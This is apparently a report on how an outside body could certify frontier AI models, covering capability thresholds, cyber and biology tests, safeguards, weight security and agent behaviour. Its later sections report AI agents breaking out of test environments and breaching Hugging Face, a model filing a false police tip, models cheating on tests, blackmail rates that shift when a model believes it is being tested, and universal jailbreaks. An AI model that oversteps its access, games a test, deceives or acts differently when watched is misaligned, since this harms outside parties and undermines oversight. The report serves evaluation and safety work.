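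Competition makes fixed limits hard for one company to keep. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The current policy drops that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. When a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic now requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. It also concludes that third parties should probably judge all relevant developers, as the best solution. A certifying body could hold them all to one absolute limit, but only if they all needed its certificate.

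### Capability thresholds with required safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or becomes unfit for release. A certifier would therefore check whether the model has reached the threshold and, if it has, whether its safeguards are good enough. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and requires adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" capability could create unprecedented pathways to severe harm and also requires safeguards during development.

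The main appeal of a pass mark based on ability is that ability is easier to test than risk. But ability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who wants to attack, what else they need and who can use the model. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often leave out a safety margin, so a model that scores just below the limit passes even if the testers failed to draw out its full ability.

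Anthropic and OpenAI each have a threshold for helping people with limited training to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's wording took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's comes from the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way, but OpenAI was still assessing models under its framework in September.

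| Element | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| How much help | Enough to "significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Compared with what | Not stated | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
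| To do what | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| What must follow | The company maintains or improves its existing protections; it recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before release |

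The two thresholds sound alike but could lead to different results. A model that helps a chemistry graduate make a known poison, but doesn't help spread it, would probably cross OpenAI's threshold and might not cross Anthropic's.

An outsider could decide only the extreme cases from this wording. Suppose Skerry gives 200 science graduates a harmless task that resembles part of making a weapon. Of the 100 who use only the tools of 2021, 20 succeed. If 21 of the 100 who use Petrel succeed, Petrel has crossed neither threshold on this evidence. If 90 succeed, it has very likely crossed both. If 35 succeed, two competent assessors could disagree, because neither company gives a number for "significantly" or "meaningful". Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and that one party's idea of good risk assessment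 may differ greatly from another's.

Anthropic also has a more exactly worded threshold, for automated research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. An outsider could apply most of this test, but would need Anthropic's internal data and would still have to judge what caused the doubling.

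OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is an example of how a developer deals with an unclear case. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra. It tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded from further tests that Astra did meet the threshold.

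A certifying body could sensibly copy the rule of acting on "cannot rule out", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. A model would fail the capability test unless the evidence showed that it was below the threshold. However, OpenAI itself made both judgements about Astra, and Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate entry for cyberattacks. Certifying each developer against its own framework would hold developers to different pass marks.

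### Who writes the standard

A committee usually writes the shared pass mark. International AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, send experts from companies, governments, universities and civil society. A working group writes a draft, the national bodies comment and vote, and the group answers the comments and revises. ISO's definition of consensus requires that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, but it doesn't require unanimity. A draft that reaches the public enquiry stage passes if two thirds of the participating national bodies support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

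Agreeing on a standard often takes about three years, because the experts are mostly volunteers with other jobs and the committee has to try to reconcile every serious objection. But the process lets people who will have to apply the standard spot unworkable requirements, and countries that took part are more likely to accept the result. It also favours organisations that can pay staff to attend for years. A large developer can do that more easily than a consumer group, and it knows more about its models than the other committee members do.

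Government rulemaking with expert groups can be slower still. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the latest revision of 25.1309 began in 1996, when the FAA asked a working group to update the rule. European regulators adopted that group's recommendations in 2003. But several groups had proposed inconsistent requirements for latent failures, which are faults that nobody detects when they occur, so in 2006 the FAA asked another group to reconcile them. That group finished in 2010. European regulators adopted its work in 2020, and the FAA issued its final rule in August 2024, 28 years after it first asked for an update. Meanwhile, the FAA dealt with new flight-control technology through "special conditions", which are rules written for one design.

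A comparable delay would leave an AI standard describing models that nobody uses any more. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recommended that many kinds of stakeholder help set safety standards, and that the process allow rapid revision. Those two aims conflict, because companies work faster alone. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. One version added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the research threshold in two. Some of these changes may well be improvements, but a developer that can rewrite its own pass mark can also lower it when a model is about to fail.

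### Prescriptive rules and goals

Standards writers also have to decide how much to specify. A prescriptive rule sets out what to build or which test to pass, as S-100 does with its fixed set of requests and 95% threshold. Developers know in advance what they must do, two assessors should reach the same answer, and a small certifying body can check compliance cheaply. But a developer can train its filters on requests like those in the test, and the rule may miss a danger its writers didn't foresee.

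A goal-based rule sets an outcome and leaves the developer to show that it has been achieved. "Extremely improbable" is a goal of this kind, and so is Anthropic's "strong argument". This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, because a better safeguard can pass without anyone rewriting the standard. It also demands much more of the assessor, who has to look for flaws in a case made by people who know the model better. Developers usually present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

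Aviation uses both goal-based and prescriptive requirements. The FAA's rule sets the goal, and its circular offers numbers and methods for meeting it. The circular also recognises more detailed guidelines from industry bodies. A manufacturer can use another method if it persuades the FAA that the method works. Requirements for evacuation equipment are prescriptive because setting a probability target is unworkable.

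S-100 could follow this pattern. Its main text could require that Petrel's safeguards prevent people with basic training from getting hazardous help, and a separate guide could set the test requests and the 95% pass mark. A small technical group could then update the guide every few months without reopening debate about the goal. Tern would have an interest in who sat on the group, so the scheme would need membership rules and a published reason for every change to the pass mark.

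## Testing what a model can do

S-100 requires Petrel's safeguards to block hazardous requests, but it doesn't require anyone to test what Petrel could do for a person who got past them. A capability threshold does require this test, and testers usually run it with the safeguards switched off.

Four areas of danger recur in the American laws and proposals for frontier models.

| Area | Harm | Ability that would enable it | Usual test |
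|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Criminals or hostile states shut down hospitals, banks or power grids | Finding unknown flaws in software and carrying an attack through many steps | Short exercises in single skills, then attacks on simulated networks |
| Biological weapons | Someone starts a deadly outbreak | Supplying expertise that an attacker lacks | Expert-level questions; trials that compare people with and without AI on harmless tasks |
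| Loss of control | An AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it | Working alone for long periods and getting around monitoring | Long tasks in a closed computer environment |
| Automated AI research | AI improves faster than companies and governments can oversee | Choosing, running and interpreting experiments with little human help | Research problems with known results; measurements of how much AI speeds up a laboratory |

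Ability tests are least suited to assessing the risk of loss of control. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes tests of whether AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) can act "in ways that might limit human oversight". But a model that could escape control may never try to, and testing whether it is inclined to try requires other methods.

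The list also omits, for example, whether models can manipulate people's beliefs, which the Institute tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the harms that most affect people.

### A capability test from start to finish

Suppose the committee behind S-100 adds a capability threshold for cyberattacks. Skerry now has to decide whether Petrel is above it.

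Skerry starts with a threat scenario in which a gang with ordinary IT skills and $5,000 breaks into a hospital's network and locks the patient records. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes threat modelling as a systematic way to anticipate how different attackers might use a model. The type of attacker affects the rest of the test. For a scenario about beginners, for example, the AI Security Institute suggests using beginners' prompts, perhaps taken from recorded conversations.

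The threshold follows from the scenario. Petrel reaches it by taking over a simulated hospital network, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. Before Tern hands over the model, Skerry writes down the threshold, the scoring rules and an outline of the report. The Institute prepares in the same way, mainly because developers often leave little time for testing before a release. Writing the threshold down first also prevents anyone from moving it after seeing the score.

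For the test tasks, Skerry builds the simulated network and adds 60 short exercises. Because it can't attack a real hospital, it needs security experts to confirm that success in the simulation is evidence of what the model could do on a real network. The exercises have to cover many skills because the Institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity.

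The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Tern supplies a version of Petrel that doesn't refuse hazardous requests. Skerry tries different prompts, connects hacking tools, allows more computation and gives Petrel some further training. Skerry practises on different tasks from the ones it will score, because tuning Petrel to the test could make it overestimate what the model can do elsewhere.

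Skerry also needs a human baseline. It pays five professional security testers and five ordinary IT workers to attack the same network. The professionals take about 30 hours each, and none of the IT workers gets in. The gang probably couldn't do this alone, so Petrel would give it a new ability. If the IT workers had succeeded in an afternoon, the threshold would be too low to be worth enforcing. Baselines are easy to get wrong because the result depends on how much time people have, whether they can use the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard.

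A cyber test is fairly simple to score, since Petrel either retrieves a hidden file from the network or doesn't. Skerry gives partial marks for completed stages to capture near misses. It also reads the logs. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models that the Institute examined used workarounds or forbidden actions to reach such files. Written answers are harder to score. The Institute has a language model grade them using a marking guide written by experts, and calibrates the model's grades against human grades.

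Finally, Skerry sets a safety margin, because it had three weeks with Petrel and real attackers will have months. It treats 2 successes in 10 attempts as crossing a threshold of 5 in 10. On the first day, with basic prompts and tools, Petrel fails all ten attempts, and if Skerry had stopped there it wouldn't have required the stronger safeguards. After two weeks of elicitation, Petrel succeeds in three of ten, so Skerry decides that the model needs them.

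All this is slow and expensive. The AI Security Institute therefore planned three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, a week or two of manual testing if those raise concerns, and several weeks of expert attacks and human trials in the most serious cases. It acknowledged that the cheaper tests may miss an ability that the more expensive ones would find. A certifying body that used tiers would have the same problem, and its clients would prefer to stop at the first tier.

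### Cyber tests in 2026

The Institute's own cyber tests, which include 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, quickly became too easy. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

The Institute also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since exceeded that trend.

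Longer tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, and its range "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on industrial controls. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. A later checkpoint (a saved version of the same model) completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Institute pointed out that estimates can change without a new model release.

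Both networks were easy targets. The attacker already had a way in, and the AI Security Institute noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders chose not to plant a route for an attacker to find. The institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

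| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the Institute hadn't seen in its ranges before. The Institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold.

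Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution: the safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of safeguards matters least to a certifying body, since a capability test is supposed to run without them. The lack of a security team matters more, because real defenders might notice an intrusion that lasts 15 hours. Skerry would also have to fix the setup error and repeat the runs before basing a decision on the results.

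Other evaluators still have unsolved tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels don't match the actual difficulty for these models, and a threshold defined as "solves Hard challenges" would have the same problem.

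Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in one cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people. The Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. A certifying body would need similar precautions, and some of them make a test less like a real attack.

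### Trials with beginners in a biology laboratory

For biological weapons, many company thresholds focus mainly on uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than without it. Models do very well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a beginner who gets a correct answer from a model may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

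Active Site, a research organisation, tested this with METR between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants had eight weeks for tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from scratch. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

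The trial's report, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, states that 5.2% of participants with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is about four people against five. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four. However, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps. This suggests some benefit, but the 16 results aren't independent, because the same people did all the steps.

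*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result on computer-based tasks. Beginners with AI outperformed both beginners with only the internet and experts. The two studies are compatible if AI supplies knowledge more easily than manual skill. A certifying body would probably judge the models dangerous if it used only the computer study, but might not if it used only the laboratory trial.

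The laboratory trial measures something closer to the harm, so it should usually count for more when a threshold concerns what beginners can make. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills. Its results were also out of date when they appeared in February 2026, because it tested models from mid-2025. At its usual pace, Tern could release three new versions of Petrel during an eight-week trial. The practical solution is probably to run human trials occasionally and use them to decide which scores on cheaper tests should cause concern, as the AI Security Institute suggests.

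### Measuring automated AI research

Tests of automated research are less mature. The TasteVal benchmark tries to measure "experimental research taste", roughly the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score so far, above the previous trend. But Mowshowitz warns that TasteVal may mostly measure experimental design, and that some answers may have leaked to the model.

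Even a sound score would cover only one part of research, so it couldn't show whether a model had crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. To determine that, a certifying body would need the company's records of how long projects took, what staff did and how much computing power they had.

### One model, two scores

A model's score depends partly on the software around it, often called a harness, which passes it information and carries out its actions. A clear example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The benchmark's makers tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of the games.

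ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in two setups. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other uses features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both setups at several levels of reasoning effort.

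| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the adapted setup than with maximum effort in the standard one. The adapted runs also cost less at every effort level. In November 2026 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous ability, but if a certifying body used a benchmark like it with a threshold of 80%, both models would be below the threshold in the standard setup and above it in the adapted one.

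Scores from different setups are easily mixed up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard setup.

ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the adapted setup to learn how well a model performs with its developer's own tools. For a dangerous ability, a certifying body should give more weight to the strongest setup that an attacker could plausibly use. It can't rely on the developer to provide that setup. OpenAI had good reason to find a better harness for ARC-AGI-3 because it wanted a high score, but Tern would want a low score on a hacking test.

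Test results also depend on how much computation the model uses. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the Institute's study of seven models on two cyber ranges, found that each tenfold increase in computation improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no plateau observed. A model's failure with little computation is therefore poor evidence about what an attacker with more could do.

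A certifying body should fix and publish the model version, reasoning effort, tools, memory, computation limit and number of attempts for each test. Readers could then compare certificates, and another laboratory could repeat the test. Readers would also know that the result didn't cover a better harness released later.

### Secret questions and saturated tests

Publishing the test questions can ruin the test. If they enter a model's training data, the model may remember the answers instead of working them out, a problem researchers call contamination. To limit it, the makers of the ARC benchmarks keep some tasks private and others semi-private, and they report leading scores only on those two sets (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

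Test questions are hard to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's computers, since the developer could record them. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests. Skerry could require the same guarantee from Tern, publish a few sample questions and replace the secret set regularly. Tern couldn't check the secret questions for mistakes, so an independent reviewer would have to.

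A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that many models score so close to the maximum that it no longer shows differences between them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, its oldest benchmark. Two of them, GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are both dated 2 September 2026, but on ARC-AGI-3 GPT-6 scored 99.95% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35%.

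A saturated test is less useful for ranking models than for deciding whether they pass. Zero Energy can no longer separate the two Astra models by success rate, but it can still show whether a model can break into a network of that kind. If the threshold is higher than the hardest test, a certifying body would need a new test. Zero Energy took five months to build and lasted for one round of testing. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

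### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

If Petrel takes over the simulated hospital even once, Skerry knows that Petrel can do so, provided that it didn't cheat, nobody leaked the solution and the setup gave no unfair help, all of which Skerry can investigate. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the prompts may have been poor, the computation limit may have been too low, Petrel may have lacked a tool that an attacker would have, or it may have recognised the test and held back.

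A low score can be accurate for the test setup and still understate a model's ability, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup that discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI then ran it with retained reasoning and condensed histories and, The Decoder reported, claimed a better result than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize lists at 30.2%.

A certificate should therefore report only that the testers' attempts failed, and under what conditions. For example, evidence can support the claim that Skerry did not get Petrel to take over the network in ten attempts with a particular setup and budget. The claim that Petrel cannot attack hospitals is much stronger, and more failed attempts would support it but not prove it.

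Before it was renamed in February 2025, the AI Security Institute considered the science too young for evaluators to certify that a system is "safe". That still seems right for frontier models, given how often better elicitation or a later version has overturned an earlier estimate. But a test can support a narrower certificate, which states that Petrel crossed a threshold and has the safeguards required above it. S-100 does not require Skerry to certify that Petrel is safe. Skerry would have more difficulty with a model that failed every attempt, because exempting it from those safeguards would mean relying on failures, which are weaker evidence than successes.

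## Testing safeguards, security and behaviour

Petrel crossed its cyber threshold in the simulated hospital, so it can pass only if Tern shows that the ability is under control. Tern could lose that control if Petrel's filters fail, somebody steals the weights and runs them without filters, Petrel goes beyond its instructions, or Tern's staff see a warning and let the work continue.

Skerry can test the filters and Petrel's behaviour, because both give results it can count. It has to inspect the security of the weights by examining the computers, access lists and locked rooms and judging whether they are good enough. It has to audit Tern itself by comparing the company's records and what its staff say with what its procedures require.

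### Safeguards against misuse

S-100 in effect measures safeguards by attack success rate, the share of attempts to get forbidden help that succeed. Petrel's rate is 3% for single messages and 12% for requests spread over a conversation. These rates understate the risk because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would have more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after 23 single messages or six conversations.

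Real attempts to get past a filter aren't independent. Many ideas fail every time, while a few work on almost everything. A technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of hazardous requests is called a universal jailbreak, and testers measure how many hours skilled attackers need to find one. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. The Institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one. That is roughly forty times as long, but seven hours is still only one working day. The Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

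The time experts need to break the safeguards would be an awkward pass mark, because it depends on who the experts are and how much access the developer gives them. It also measures only how hard a technique is to find, and once somebody posts a working one online, the next attacker may need no expertise. Skerry should therefore also measure how quickly Tern reacts. It could use its own technique from an ordinary customer account and time how long Tern takes to notice, block the account and repair the filter. Safeguards that take experts seven hours to break are much more useful if Tern closes each gap the same day than if it takes a month.

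Another weakness of S-100 is that a filter that blocks every request would pass it. Stronger safeguards usually hinder some honest users. When Anthropic brought back its Claude Fable 5 model in July 2026 with a new classifier (a program that flags suspicious requests), Montti (2026) warned in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that the classifier might produce false positives. A second requirement, limiting the share of harmless requests the safeguards may block, would stop Tern from passing with a useless product.

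### Security of the weights

Tern's filters run on its own servers, so a thief who has Petrel's weights can run the model elsewhere without them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
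|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

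An inspector might start by asking how many copies of Petrel's weights exist and where they are. S-100 allows only named staff to access the weights, so the inspector would compare the list of names with the access logs and the permissions on the machines. Because weights are very large files, limits on outgoing data can make stealing them take weeks instead of minutes. The inspector would also check how Tern vets the people on the list and whether outside specialists have tried to break in.

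The inspector has to examine the running system, because descriptions of it can be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a test environment that its designers considered isolated. The agents went through an internal service that supplied software packages, and many separate workloads shared the same login for it. Anthropic searched its own test records and found various misconfigurations that its models had used, although its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that none of these compromised outside systems.

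An inspection is less conclusive at the higher levels. Skerry can hire a skilled hacker for three weeks to check SL2, but it can't hire a thousand for several years, so a finding of SL5 would depend almost entirely on the inspector's judgement. RAND's attacker budgets may also be out of date. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, an "amateur" with $1,000 could have paid for five attacks on the Zero Energy network. Real attackers would face defenders and safeguards, but a scheme that uses the levels should probably revise the budgets as AI makes attacks cheaper.

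### Behaviour when a model acts alone

A model can also do damage while working for honest people by going further than they asked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's tests and daily work. Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

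In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip, claiming to recall somebody "matching the description", although the site gave no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they did not prohibit submitting forms.

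That run might have passed a test that checked only for broken instructions. Skerry needs a broader requirement, such as "does nothing that the user would obviously have forbidden", and somebody has to judge the doubtful cases.

Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Skerry could test Petrel for this by giving it tasks that can't be finished within the rules, leaving a forbidden way to finish them available, and counting how often Petrel stops and reports the problem.

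Persistence did more damage at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how agents running on these models got out of their test environment on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test problems, and used login details that other people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents were trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

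OpenAI points out that the agents ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic reviews used in its products, and that the model mainly responsible was a prototype it never intended to release. It also maintains that its production guardrails would have recognised the activity as unsafe. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, assessed the agents' behaviour separately. OpenAI's points are good reasons not to treat the incident as a test of GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards on. But they also mean that a certificate for the released product would depend more on those safeguards. If a model attacks strangers' computers whenever nothing stops it, its filters have to be much more reliable than those of a model that gives up and asks for help.

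How often such behaviour occurs depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of the AI Security Institute's cyber test with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts of the company's own testing and training that found only four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In most of those transcripts, Claude presumably had little opportunity to break in anywhere. Skerry can't estimate Petrel's behaviour in an office from either figure, so it needs rates for the jobs that customers will give Petrel and for the worst situations that those jobs could plausibly lead to.

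### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. Skerry learns something important if Petrel breaks the rules while it suspects a test, but if Petrel follows them, Skerry can't be sure that Petrel would do the same for a customer.

Developers publish some measurements in system cards, which describe a model's testing. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. This figure is a minimum for how often the model recognised a test, because a model can do so without writing it in the transcript.

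In a study of harmful behaviour by AI agents, also from 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a motive to blackmail an executive and told it to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that it was in a test, and in 55.1% of those in which it stated that the situation was real. Suppose Petrel behaved like this and recognised four tests in five. Skerry would measure blackmail in about 16% of its runs, although the rate in similar real situations would be 55%.

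The comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because Claude formed its own opinion in each run and something else in its reasoning could have influenced both that opinion and its behaviour. Anthropic had also seen no such behaviour in real deployments. Even so, the gap is large enough that a certifying body shouldn't accept a behavioural score without knowing how often the model suspected a test.

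A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as an exercise. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The mistaken belief doesn't fully excuse the behaviour, because when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. In recreated versions of these scenarios, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to between 31% and 33% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*.

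Skerry could reduce the problem by building its tests from records of real work, including untidy files and half-finished instructions. It should also publish how often Petrel mentioned a test, and compare the runs in which it did with the others. Anthropic has published case studies of agents hiding what they had done, so that evaluators can measure similar failures.

### Teams of agents

Skerry's sample certificate covers one copy of Petrel. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that it should not cover several copies working together unless Skerry tests them as a group.

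*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same jobs. The team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated no one unnecessarily would have to treat 27 people at $4,000 each and discharge 73 at $500 each, an average of $1,445. The agents had to decide how to balance missed cases against money.

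Teams decided differently from single agents, and the size of the gap depended on the model and the job. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times. When the job was recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other four models. A certifying body therefore couldn't assume that a team's gap on one job would be similar on another.

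Srinivasan and colleagues offer diffusion of responsibility as their main explanation, with each programmer keeping to its own part of the job. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job but explained the news results much less well.

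Some obvious remedies, including group chats and having agents review each other's work for safety, didn't reliably work. The most reliable one combined a written safety specification with a "safety lead", an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. This brought teams back to the single-agent range on the sepsis job, but left Opus 4.6 teams 8 points behind on the news job.

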